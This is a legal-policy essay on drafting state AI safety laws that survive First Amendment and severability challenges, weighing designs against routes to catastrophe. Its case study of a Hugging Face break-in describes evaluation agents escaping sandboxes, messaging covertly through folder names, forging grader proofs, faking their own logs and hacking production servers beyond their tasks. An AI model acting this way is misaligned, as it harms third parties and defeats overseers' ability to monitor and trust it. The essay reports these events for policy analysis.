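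The legislature then needs to document the harm with evidence a judge can check. It should call witnesses who ran the tests, ask them about control groups and failed attempts, and put their full results in the public record unless publication would help an attacker. Developers should testify as well. The *Turner* Court accepted evidence from companies with a stake in the outcome, partly because much of it came with figures that others could verify. The legislature should also describe the weaknesses in the evidence, because the developer's lawyers will find them anyway.

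The legislature needs to explain separately how each duty reduces the harm. For a publication duty, the state might show that outside researchers found flaws in a published test and that the developer fixed them. If nobody can give an example, the legislature should consider having developers send the information to an agency instead.

The legislature should also record the alternatives it rejected. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state doesn't have to choose the least restrictive option, but it can still lose if it ignores an approach that has worked elsewhere. Massachusetts lost *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), a case about protests outside abortion clinics, partly because it hadn't seriously tried narrower measures that other places used. By contrast, before Congress passed the TikTok law, federal officials had negotiated with TikTok's owner over a proposed security agreement and concluded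 that it wouldn't solve the problem.

Findings for a duty to test and contain models that can break into computers might read:

> (a) In July 2026 an AI system broke into another company's computers while its developer was testing it. The developer's public report is part of the record of this bill. (b) A developer that knows a model has this ability can isolate the model before running it. This Act requires developers to test for the ability and to isolate models that have it. (c) The Legislature considered relying on voluntary precautions, which did not prevent this incident, and on criminal hacking law, which generally applies only when a person intended the break-in.

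A developer could still argue that one incident is too few to justify the law, or that better voluntary precautions would now be enough. The committee should put those objections to its witnesses before the vote, so that the state's lawyers can answer them in court.

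## Severability, and limiting what a court can strike

Even a well-documented law can lose a provision in court. A state may be able to justify requiring developers to isolate dangerous models but not requiring them to publish risk forecasts. The judge could then block either the publication duty alone or the whole statute. The outcome depends partly on how the developer frames its lawsuit, but more on whether the other duties still work without the publication duty, which the drafter controls.

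### Attacking a law in general

A developer can bring an as-applied challenge, which attacks a law's use against that developer, or a facial challenge, which attacks the law in general. Outside speech cases, facial challenges rarely succeed because, under *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the challenger normally has to show that the law would be invalid in every situation.

The overbreadth rule, which xAI invoked in Minnesota, makes it easier to challenge an entire law in speech cases, where a law can fail even if it has many proper uses. Courts allow this because people who fear an overbroad law may keep quiet instead of breaking it and defending themselves later.

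The Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) made this rule much harder to use. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, had challenged Florida and Texas laws on content moderation. The parties and the lower courts focused almost entirely on Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage, but the laws might also have covered how Gmail filters messages, how Etsy displays reviews or how Uber runs its service. The Court sent both cases back, saying a judge must work out everything a law covers, decide which applications are unconstitutional, and block the whole law only if those "substantially outweigh its constitutional ones".

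### How lower courts have used *Moody*

The Florida case shows how much this can hurt a challenger. In June 2026 Judge Robert Hinkle found that the First Amendment protects the feeds of the six platforms the challengers had described. He also found that one provision, on posts about political candidates, was "literally impossible" to obey unless a platform shut down. He still refused to rule for the challengers without a trial (Masnick, 2026, *Judge Says Florida's Social Media Law Is "Literally Impossible" To Obey*). Hinkle had first blocked the law five years earlier. He set the trial for September (Atkins, 2026, *Free Speech Fight Over Fla. Social Media Law Goes To Trial*).

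In October the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a facial challenge to a Georgia law that requires parental consent before children under 16 open social media accounts. NetChoice had named some affected companies, such as Meta and Reddit, but hadn't given the court even a full list of its members that the law covers, according to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026). In the SB 976 case on addictive feeds, Nelson required a survey of every covered service, though he acknowledged that this might be unrealistic.

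Facial challenges still succeed when a duty raises the same problem for everyone it covers. For this reason, the Ninth Circuit in 2024 blocked the requirement in California's Age-Appropriate Design Code that businesses write reports on risks to children. Every covered business had to give an opinion about harmful content, so the court didn't need to survey them. California couldn't save the requirement by pointing to harmless provisions elsewhere in the Code, because the court judged each provision separately.

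In March 2026 the same court kept five other Design Code provisions blocked as vague because they relied on undefined phrases such as "materially detrimental" to a child's well-being. Judge Milan Smith wrote that a business couldn't tell whether this covered lost sleep or hurt feelings. California argued that two of the provisions were clear enough because they required a business to know, or have reason to know, of the harm, but the court rejected this because the harm itself was undefined. A scienter requirement in an AI statute would have the same weakness if the statute didn't say what the developer must know.

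A challenger can also avoid the speech question. The Fifth Circuit continued to block a Texas requirement that platforms monitor and filter content because the requirement conflicted with Section 230, a federal statute that limits platforms' liability for other people's posts.

Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, counts *Moody* among the decisions that weaken AI companies' speech defences. That may be true of laws covering every chatbot, but *Moody* gives frontier AI laws less protection. If a law covers perhaps a dozen companies, a challenger could probably describe how it applies to all of them in one court filing. A duty to publish a catastrophic-risk assessment also requires much the same thing of each company, as the Design Code reports did. *Moody* helps more with duties to secure weights or contain hacking models, because a developer would struggle to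 show that most applications of those duties burden speech at all.

### What survives when one part fails

When a court finds one part of a law invalid, it has to decide whether the rest can remain in force. Courts reviewing federal statutes start from the principle that they should remove no more than they must. *Ayotte v. Planned Parenthood of Northern New England* (2006) concerned a New Hampshire law that required doctors to notify a parent before performing an abortion on a minor, with no exception for medical emergencies that threatened her health but not her life. Lower courts blocked the whole law. The Supreme Court unanimously told them to consider a narrower order covering only the emergencies, but said that a court may not rewrite a statute or keep a remainder that the legislature wouldn't have wanted.

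In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court went further towards saving the rest of the statute. Congress banned most automated calls to mobile phones in 1991, and in 2015 it exempted calls to collect government-backed debts. Political consultants who wanted to make automated calls argued that the exemption favoured one subject over others. They won on that point, but seven justices voted to remove the exemption and keep the ban. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for three of them, thought judges were bad at guessing what a past Congress would have wanted. He said courts should follow a severability clause if the statute has one, and otherwise presume that the rest of the statute survives if it can function as a law.

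For a state statute, federal courts apply the state's own severability law. California requires an invalid part to be separable in three ways:

- grammatically, so that a court can remove it without changing the wording of other provisions;
- functionally, so that the remaining provisions can operate by themselves;
- volitionally, so that the legislature would have passed the remainder if it had known the part would fail.

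Volitional separability is easier to show than it sounds. According to Smith, the court asks whether lawmakers would have preferred the remaining part of the law to nothing, not whether they would have preferred the complete law, which they nearly always would.

A severability clause states that the rest of the law should stand if a court strikes part of it. California courts presume that the rest survives if the law has such a clause, but they may also sever a law that has none. Judges can decline to follow a clause, especially when following it would require them to redraft the law. In *Whole Woman's Health v. Hellerstedt* (2016), Texas had required courts to preserve every valid application of its abortion-clinic rules, down to individual patients. The Supreme Court struck down the two contested requirements entirely, because applying the clause would have meant working through them case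 by case. A clause is much more useful when the statute is divided into parts a judge can separate.

### What happened to the Design Code

The Design Code had no severability clause, and several of its sections depended on the risk reports. When the Ninth Circuit blocked the reports in 2024, it also blocked the sections that referred to them, because those sections no longer made grammatical sense. Goldman, a critic of the law, concluded in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code* that the ruling had gutted key parts of it. A working group on children's data survived because it could give advice without the reports.

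The hardest problem was a provision that let businesses avoid penalties by fixing a violation within 90 days of a warning. It applied only to businesses that had complied with the reporting rules, so striking those rules removed it too. The attorney general could then still seek penalties, but businesses would have lost the chance to avoid them by fixing violations. In March 2025 Judge Beth Labson Freeman blocked the entire Code, partly because she thought the legislature wouldn't have passed it without the 90-day period. Lawmakers had considered versions with no such period and with a 45-day one, and passed the bill only after the period became 90 days.

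Smith found this history inconclusive, because the same amendments had changed other parts of the bill, including exemptions for broadband providers. He also doubted that the Code had become a strict-liability law, since the attorney general would apparently still have to prove negligence or intent. But he couldn't tell from the record whether the legislature had considered the 90-day period essential, so he sent the question back to Freeman. The courts still hadn't settled how much of the Code could remain in force, three and a half years after the legislature passed it unanimously.

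*Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated* lists age estimation, privacy-protective default settings and signals that tell children when someone is tracking them among the provisions that could now take effect. But Holland & Knight (2026) warned that California might not enforce the Code for some time, since it had agreed to hold off during an earlier round of the case. California's emissions law, SB 253, now faces a similar dispute over whether it can survive without Scope 3 reporting.

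### One statute, drafted twice

The Design Code's problem would be easy to repeat in an AI safety law. Suppose a bill has these five sections:

> 1. This Act applies to large frontier developers.
> 2. A developer shall maintain the security measures described in its risk report.
> 3. Before releasing a model, a developer shall publish a risk report that assesses the catastrophic risk from the model and describes the security measures needed to reduce it.
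> 4. A developer shall notify the state within 72 hours of any incident of a type identified in its risk report.
> 5. The Attorney General may seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer that has published a risk report may avoid the penalty by correcting the violation within 45 days.

If a court strikes section 3, almost nothing is left. Section 2 no longer requires any security measures, because the report was supposed to describe them. Section 4 no longer has a list of incidents. The correction period in section 5 fails for the same reason the Design Code's did. The state can still define who is covered and fine them, but the law no longer gives them any duties to violate. A severability clause wouldn't change this, because a judge can keep a provision that still works but can't write the missing list of security measures.

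A better draft makes each duty complete in itself:

> 1. This Act applies to large frontier developers.
> 2. A developer shall keep the weights of its unreleased models on systems that only its authorised staff can enter, and shall test those controls every six months.
> 3. (a) Before releasing a model, a developer shall publish a report that assesses the catastrophic risk from the model. (b) While a court order stops the state from enforcing paragraph (a) against a developer, that developer shall instead send the state the date and result of each test it has run of the model's ability to help build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
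> 4. A developer shall notify the state within 72 hours of learning that someone has stolen its model weights or that its model has broken into another organisation's computers.
> 5. The Attorney General may seek up to $1 million for each violation of section 2, 3 or 4, and may enforce each section separately. A developer may avoid a penalty under section 3 by correcting the violation within 45 days. The Legislature would have enacted sections 2 and 4 without section 3.

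Now the same ruling removes only paragraph (a). The security and incident duties continue, and the attorney general can still enforce them. The correction period also survives because it no longer depends on a published report. The last sentence addresses volitional separability, but a judge will find it more convincing if the hearings show that lawmakers wanted to prevent theft and break-ins for its own sake.

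Paragraph (b) is a fallback provision, which applies only if a court blocks the state's first choice. Congress used one in a 1985 budget law that gave the Comptroller General, an official whom Congress can remove, a role in ordering spending cuts. Under the law, Congress would vote on the cuts itself if a court rejected that arrangement. The Supreme Court rejected it in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), and the fallback took effect.

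A fallback can also weaken the defence of the main rule, because a developer would cite paragraph (b) as a less restrictive alternative. If the legislature can't explain what publication adds, it should probably enact the fallback as the main rule.

SB 53 has some of the first draft's weakness, because its duty to follow a safety framework makes sense only if the developer has one. A court might strike the duty to publish the framework and keep the duties to write and follow it, but the attorney general would then find it harder to detect violations. If a court struck the duty to write the framework, it would probably have to strike the duty to follow it too.

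### When a court removes an exemption

Severing an exemption makes a law cover more people. In *Barr*, the political consultants won their argument but still couldn't make their calls, and debt collectors who weren't part of the case lost their permission to make theirs. Justice Neil Gorsuch objected that this gave the challengers no real relief and harmed people outside the lawsuit. Kavanaugh answered that the First Amendment required equal treatment, which a court can provide by applying the restriction to everyone if the wider restriction is constitutional.

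The Design Code could raise the same problem. It forbids businesses to collect children's data beyond what a service needs, unless they have a compelling reason related to children's "best interests". EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* points out that this vague phrase appears only in exceptions, so the legislature could easily remove it. That would cure the vagueness, but deleting the exceptions without replacing them would make the conditional limits absolute.

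If a court decided that the exemption for universities in New York's RAISE Act improperly favoured academic speakers and severed it, the Act would cover any university that met its thresholds. Few do, so the practical effect would be small. Severing an exemption for open-weight developers or safety researchers would have a much larger effect, because the court's order could impose duties on people the legislature had deliberately left out. Those people might also have had no chance to argue against the order.

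A drafter can reduce this danger by writing a narrower duty instead of a broad one with exemptions. If the legislature needs an exemption, it should specify whether it would rather lose the exemption or the duty, and give organisations that lose the exemption time to comply. In *Barr*, Kavanaugh wrote that nobody should be liable for debt-collection calls made while the exemption was in force, and an AI statute could include the same protection for conduct covered by its own exemptions.

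### Who the court's order protects

When a judge rules against a law, the judge orders officials not to enforce it, but the law stays on the books. The order may protect only some of the companies the law regulates. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a dispute over an executive order on birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against "universal" injunctions, which protect people who haven't sued. Justice Barrett wrote that they "likely exceed the equitable authority that Congress has granted to federal courts", according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Calls Universal Injunctions Into Doubt* (2025). Plaintiffs can still get wider relief by bringing a class action or by showing that they need a broad order to get complete relief themselves, according to Weil's *Supreme Court Ends Universal Injunctions* (2025).

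When the Sixth Circuit upheld Ohio's law on children's social media accounts in June 2026, Judge Kevin Ritz dissented but would have protected only NetChoice's members from the law (Masnick, 2026, *Moral Panic Beats First Amendment In Sixth Circuit's Ohio Social Media Ruling*). If an injunction against SB 53 protected only xAI, California could still enforce the law against OpenAI and Google. Paragraph (b) of the redrafted statute allows for this by applying the fallback only to a developer that has a court order.

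But the limit may not protect an AI safety law for long. A dozen wealthy companies can each sue, or sue together through a trade association, and once an appeals court has ruled for one, the others in that circuit can rely on its opinion. *CASA* also applies only to federal courts, so it doesn't stop a state judge from blocking a state law for everyone. And it didn't decide whether federal courts can set aside a federal agency's rule entirely, which matters for any AI law that leaves its details to a federal agency.

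Staggered effective dates can limit the damage further. A legislature could start security and incident duties in January and publication duties a year later. The state could gain experience with the easier provisions before it had to defend the hardest ones, and a court might dismiss an early attack on the later duties as premature. The Ninth Circuit found a challenge to SB 976's age-verification rules premature, partly because platforms might be able to check ages without asking users for anything. The delay also gives developers time to sue before a duty begins, and a company that waits too long, as xAI did in Minnesota, may find it harder to get an emergency order. The drawback is that the state goes without the later duties for a year, which is easier to accept for a public report than for a rule that prevents model theft.

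### The case against relying on severability

Critics of severability clauses argue that they reward careless drafting. A legislature can pass a law that goes too far, knowing that a court will probably trim it, and companies have to obey the excessive parts until someone wins a lawsuit. In *Ayotte*, the Supreme Court warned against letting legislatures write overly broad laws and leave judges to decide whom those laws may properly cover. The objection is strong against a standard clause added to a vague bill, but weaker against the redrafted statute, because writing separate sections makes lawmakers decide what each duty is for and whether they would want it alone.

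Developers can still defeat a carefully divided law one lawsuit at a time. Google, Meta and TikTok have so far lost their separate suits against SB 976, but similar suits could do more harm to a frontier AI law because it would cover so few companies. If three of 12 covered developers won as-applied rulings against a testing duty, the duty would no longer apply to a quarter of them, possibly including the company with the most dangerous model. The state would also have to defend several cases at once, and federal law usually makes it pay the legal fees of developers that win a final judgment. Separate sections can't prevent this, but a state can make such suits harder to win by letting developers choose among several ways to meet a duty. A company that objects to one test on speech grounds would then have to explain why it couldn't use another.

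## How much protection against catastrophe each design gives up

A drafter can narrow, document and divide an AI safety law until it would survive almost any lawsuit, but the law may still do little to prevent the disasters it was meant to address. Its value depends on which dangers it covers and what it does about them.

### Six routes to catastrophe

Besides the hacking, biological attacks and loss of control named in SB 53's findings, a drafter has to consider who can get hold of a dangerous model and whether the law covers its developer. That makes six routes:

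- Weapons help through answers: a person asks a chatbot how to make or spread a pathogen, then does the work by hand.
- AI-run cyberattacks: a criminal or hostile government sends an AI agent to attack a power grid or hospital network, and the agent does most of the work.
- Loss of control inside a developer: a model acts against its developer's wishes during training, testing or internal use.
- Theft of weights: an outsider copies the model and runs it without the developer's safeguards.
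- Open release of dangerous weights: the developer publishes the weights, so anyone can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies.
- Dangerous models below the compute line: a model trained with too little computing power to count as a frontier model becomes capable of serious harm anyway.

### What each design covers

The table rates the version of each design that is most likely to survive a First Amendment challenge, which is often not the one that would protect people best. "Prevents" means the law requires someone to block the harm, though any safeguard can fail. "Detects" means someone learns of the danger, perhaps in time to stop it. "Deters" means a company has a financial reason to be careful.

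| Route | Output limits | Developer duties | Disclosure | Licensing | Procurement conditions | Fault-based liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons help through answers | Prevents | Detects | Detects | Misses | Misses | Deters |
| AI-run cyberattacks | Misses | Prevents | Detects | Prevents | Detects | Deters |
| Loss of control inside a developer | Misses | Prevents | Detects | Misses | Misses | Deters |
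| Theft of weights | Misses | Prevents | Detects | Prevents, from release | Prevents, for state suppliers | Deters |
| Open release of dangerous weights | Misses | Detects | Detects | Prevents | Misses | Deters |
| Models below the compute line | Prevents, for answers | Misses | Misses | Misses | Detects | Deters |

Output limits are the only design that blocks answers that help with weapons. In the table, a duty to remove such help is an output limit, but a duty to test for it and a ban on hacking by AI agents are developer duties.

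Disclosure prevents harm only if somebody acts on the information. It protects even less when the company writes the standard it has to meet. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that its own framework promised for models with high hacking ability. The dispute was about what OpenAI had meant by "in conjunction with" in that framework. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said the safeguards were required only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that this one couldn't.

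A release licence is the only design that stops a developer from publishing dangerous weights. It does not protect against loss of control inside the company, because it applies only when the company wants to release something.

Procurement conditions cover little, but they don't need a compute threshold. A state can demand test results from any supplier, however small its model.

Liability deters all harms somewhat, but it deters the largest harms least. A developer worth $500 billion could pay for at most a twentieth of $10 trillion in damage, so liability would give it far less reason for caution than the danger warrants.

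### What happened at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, is a good test of these ratings because investigators have documented it in detail. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a test in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking and launched tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes (isolated computing environments). The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they could download software packages through an internal service called Artifactory. According to OpenAI's technical report, most of the later activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

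Some of the 898 tasks seem to have been impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of them, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Agents given such tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave each other messages in Artifactory folder names. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way. They soon worked out how to forge the code that proves a successful attack. But they wrongly assumed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it, so they looked for details of how the scoring worked.

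Hugging Face seemed likely to have those details. The agents used login credentials that its users had left exposed online, then exploited flaws in its systems. About 700 agents took part, and METR found they joined despite recognising the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and went from controlling one machine to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

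OpenAI's report also gives the dates on which the company could have stepped in:

- Around 26 May, agents in training got onto the internet through Artifactory, and an internal team noticed some of this activity.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning in the research network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run didn't have to stop.
- On 5 July, after Artifactory had crashed, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and closed the gaps they had found.
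- On 7 July, hacking tests resumed. Agents reached the internet again the next day.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible on 20 July.

### What four kinds of law would have required

SB 53 was in force throughout. Before the attack, OpenAI had to meet the law's framework and internal-risk duties, but neither required a particular kind of sandbox. The law added no duties during the attack, and afterwards OpenAI had to report the break-in only if it was a "critical safety incident". Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the four categories of incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers models that deceive their developers, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. They concluded that OpenAI arguably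 had no duty to report, mainly because a break-in with limited damage falls so far short of mass death. On 10 August, a state emergency official told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" (Mission Local).

Both of those judgements came before METR published its findings, which strengthen the argument that the agents used deception. METR found that about 7% of the agents in its dataset had faked some of the commands or results in their own activity records. OpenAI says the agents were almost always trying to fool the automated graders, not people, and that the tampering it observed didn't affect the logs its graders and monitors use. The official may still have been right, because the state would also have to show an increase in catastrophic risk.

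A reporting duty would have been most useful before July. OpenAI told the public about the break-in a day after connecting it to its own agents, so a 15-day deadline would have added little. But if SB 53 had covered escapes that hurt nobody, the 15 days would have started when the internal team noticed the internet access in May. California's Office of Emergency Services would have had a report by about 10 June, four weeks before the agents got out again. It couldn't have ordered OpenAI to stop the tests, but it could have asked why they were continuing.

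A duty to contain dangerous models would have given more protection. The capability clause drafted earlier requires testing only "before releasing a model", so its testing requirement would not have covered this model, which OpenAI never planned to release. The clause's ban on operating a hacking-capable model without adequate controls would still have applied. Because the agents escaped during a hacking test, a drafter should require containment before the first such test.

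The duty should also require a developer to halt a run when agents get past a barrier, and to keep it halted until someone outside the project has checked the repair. This would probably have stopped the run on 27 June or delayed the restart on 7 July. It might not have prevented the attack, because the agents then used a previously unknown flaw that a reviewer could also have missed. After the attack, the state could have required lasting repairs like those OpenAI chose to make, such as removing Artifactory from that research environment.

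A release licence would not have applied, because OpenAI was keeping the model to itself. A licence to train or run models, as Mark and Scher propose, would have applied, but an official deciding whether to grant one would want to see the model's hacking scores, and OpenAI was collecting those scores when the agents escaped. Licensing the test facility might work better, as a state might license a laboratory that handles dangerous germs. The official would inspect the barriers without reading anything the model wrote, so a court would have good reason to apply the lenient rule from *Thomas*, the Chicago parks case. The agency could have suspended the licence during the attack if somebody had told it about the alerts. Afterwards, the agency would have decided when testing could resume, a decision OpenAI made itself.

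A liability rule wouldn't have required OpenAI to do anything before or during the attack, and OpenAI would have been under no pressure except the prospect of damages. Afterwards, a claim that required knowledge would depend on who understood the June and July alerts. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand the significance of the agents' messages at the time. A negligence claim wouldn't require proof of that knowledge.

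A lawsuit can also obtain records that outside investigators don't get. OpenAI's agreement with METR, for example, did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or OpenAI's own response. But litigation is slow, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

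### When the only help is an answer

Suppose instead that a man with some laboratory training spends three months asking a chatbot why his virus cultures keep dying. He never mentions an attack, and each question is one a student might ask. The chatbot's answers solve his problem, and he later releases the virus in an airport. The developer could have obeyed every containment and security rule and still have helped him, since its servers were secure, the model never left them, and no agent touched anyone else's computer.

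Of the six designs, only an output limit makes anyone withhold answers that help with weapons. SB 53 would require a report once enough people had died. Its 24-hour duty to warn an authority about imminent danger, which Counsel Stack reprints, applies only to a critical safety incident, and a user's plans don't seem to count as one until they cause harm. A duty to test for weapons help might reveal before release that the model gives it, and victims might win damages if the developer had known its filter was failing.

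Some lawsuits already concern violence by chatbot users, though on a much smaller scale than a catastrophe. Florida's suit against OpenAI cites the alleged use of ChatGPT by the man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. British Columbia has sued over a school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

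The British Columbia claim suggests a partial substitute for an output limit. A state could require developers to review accounts that their own systems flag, and to suspend or report users who appear to be planning mass violence. This duty would govern how a company responds to a threat it has found, without restricting what the model can discuss with everyone else. But it would raise serious privacy questions, and it wouldn't catch the man with the virus cultures, who showed no sign of planning violence.

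### Are answers still the main danger?

Salib argued in 2024 that a law that doesn't regulate outputs misses what matters most, but much of the evidence from 2026 suggests that the danger has shifted towards what AI systems do, how well developers secure them and how developers use them internally. Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts within days of OpenAI's, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In August OpenAI said that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached the company's critical threshold for hacking, and it paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI warned in its report that criminals will copy the methods its agents used, and called such attacks a "credible near-term threat". Arnold and Llerena expect developers' internal models to stay ahead of the public ones, often with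 fewer safeguards. None of these dangers depends on a person reading an answer, so the First Amendment barely limits what a state can do about them.

The two sides disagree partly about what "output" means. In a broad sense, the term includes an agent's commands to a server. If courts let a state regulate those commands as conduct, the state can address much of what worries Salib without proving that chatbots' answers are unprotected.

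He is still right about weapons advice, though the recent incidents may make it look less important than it is. A break-in leaves logs and a victim who complains, but a conversation about a pathogen may leave no sign that anyone would notice before an attack. The break-ins disclosed so far did limited damage, while one successful engineered pandemic could kill millions of people. Models have also had much of the relevant knowledge since at least 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outscored expert virologists on laboratory questions. A state that avoids regulating answers can therefore still regulate most routes to catastrophe, but the one it gives up may be the deadliest.

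How much protection it gives up in practice depends on what developers do voluntarily. Most leading companies already train their models to refuse weapons questions, so a legal limit matters mainly if they loosen that training or a competitor never adopts it. Companies could well loosen it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a Future of Life Institute assessment that found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger levels.

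### Combinations that recover coverage

**Containment and early reports.** The safest addition in court is a duty to report escapes before anyone gets hurt. Arnold and Llerena would make developers report thefts and losses of control even when no harm follows, and would let an agency adjust the list. A clause might combine this with the duty to stop:

> A large frontier developer must notify the agency within 72 hours of learning that a model has gained access to a computer or network beyond what the developer allowed, even if the access caused no harm or occurred during a test. The developer must stop the run and may not resume it until a qualified person outside the project has confirmed in writing that the access is closed.

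Under a duty to report losses of control, nobody would have to decide whether the model was being deceptive or how far catastrophic risk had risen. The First Amendment risk is small because the developer only reports an event to an agency. The main drawback is the number of reports, since OpenAI has counted more than 80 losses of control in its own testing. The agency could accept a monthly list of escapes that stayed inside the developer's network.

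**Independent investigations.** A state could also require an outside investigation after a serious escape. METR thinks a full investigation should examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's own investigation of the Hugging Face attack covered neither question. The statute should let the agency set the scope, and the investigator should report to the state for the same reason Illinois's auditors should.

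A legislature could cover AI answers that help with weapons by combining the weapons-testing clause with liability for known failures and a safe harbour for developers that fix the failures they find. This adds a moderate legal risk, mostly from the duty to remove dangerous help. The liability section should be written to remain in force on its own, so that developers still have a reason to maintain their filters if a court strikes down that duty.

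A legislature can also act outside AI law, for example by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers. This rule doesn't regulate any developer's speech, and it applies whichever model the buyer consulted, including an open model or one below the compute line. It wouldn't stop an attacker who could get the materials another way. Developers would also cite it as a less restrictive alternative to an output limit, so the legislature should record why screening isn't enough.

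The gap left by open weights is the hardest to close. Short of requiring a full licence, a state could make every covered developer submit its test results and then wait 30 days before publishing weights. Officials could use the time to warn hospitals and utilities, or to seek a court order against a particular release. Because no official could refuse permission, the rule would avoid the discretion that got Lakewood's newspaper permits struck down, but a developer could still call the delay a prior restraint. The rule also wouldn't reach developers abroad. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local that "countless" open models are already free to download and that many come from overseas.

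To cover models below the compute threshold, the state could apply its liability rules and any output limit to every developer, and keep the threshold only for the expensive duties. But the law would then cover small firms and university groups, which would make more sympathetic challengers than OpenAI.

### Losses that speech law didn't cause

The First Amendment causes only some of the gaps in current laws. It makes it hard for legislators to keep a margin of safety around AI answers about weapons, require published forecasts of risk, restrict research papers, or stop the open release of a model. It has little to do with SB 53's failure to cover the Hugging Face break-in.

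That failure was mostly political. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down, and Wiener believes it would have covered the incident. Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", according to KQED. Legislators then weakened SB 53 before passing it. They limited some reportable incidents to those that cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, among other changes listed in a California State Assembly analysis. Neither of these two changes did much to protect the law from a speech challenge.

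The compromise may have made a challenge easier. Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models* reports that analysts expected the governor to prefer SB 53 because it replaced engineering requirements with disclosure. Requiring a shutdown mechanism regulates conduct, while requiring a published framework compels speech, so California gave up protection and took on more constitutional risk. The California Legislature wrote in the statute that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but it didn't make due care a requirement. The politics may be changing, since OpenAI's leaders, who opposed SB 1047, now want California to strengthen SB 53.

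Other gaps remain because closing them would be expensive or would slow research. METR estimates that even its narrow, six-day investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI provided free. Stricter isolation slows research because agents that can't download software can't do many of the tasks developers want to test.

Careful drafting can't protect a state law from federal preemption. A three-year bar like the one in the June draft of the Great American AI Act would displace both a state's containment duty and its disclosure duty, even if both were constitutional. It probably wouldn't displace general laws, including the public nuisance and unfair competition laws that Bonta is using against OpenAI, but those mostly help after something has gone wrong.
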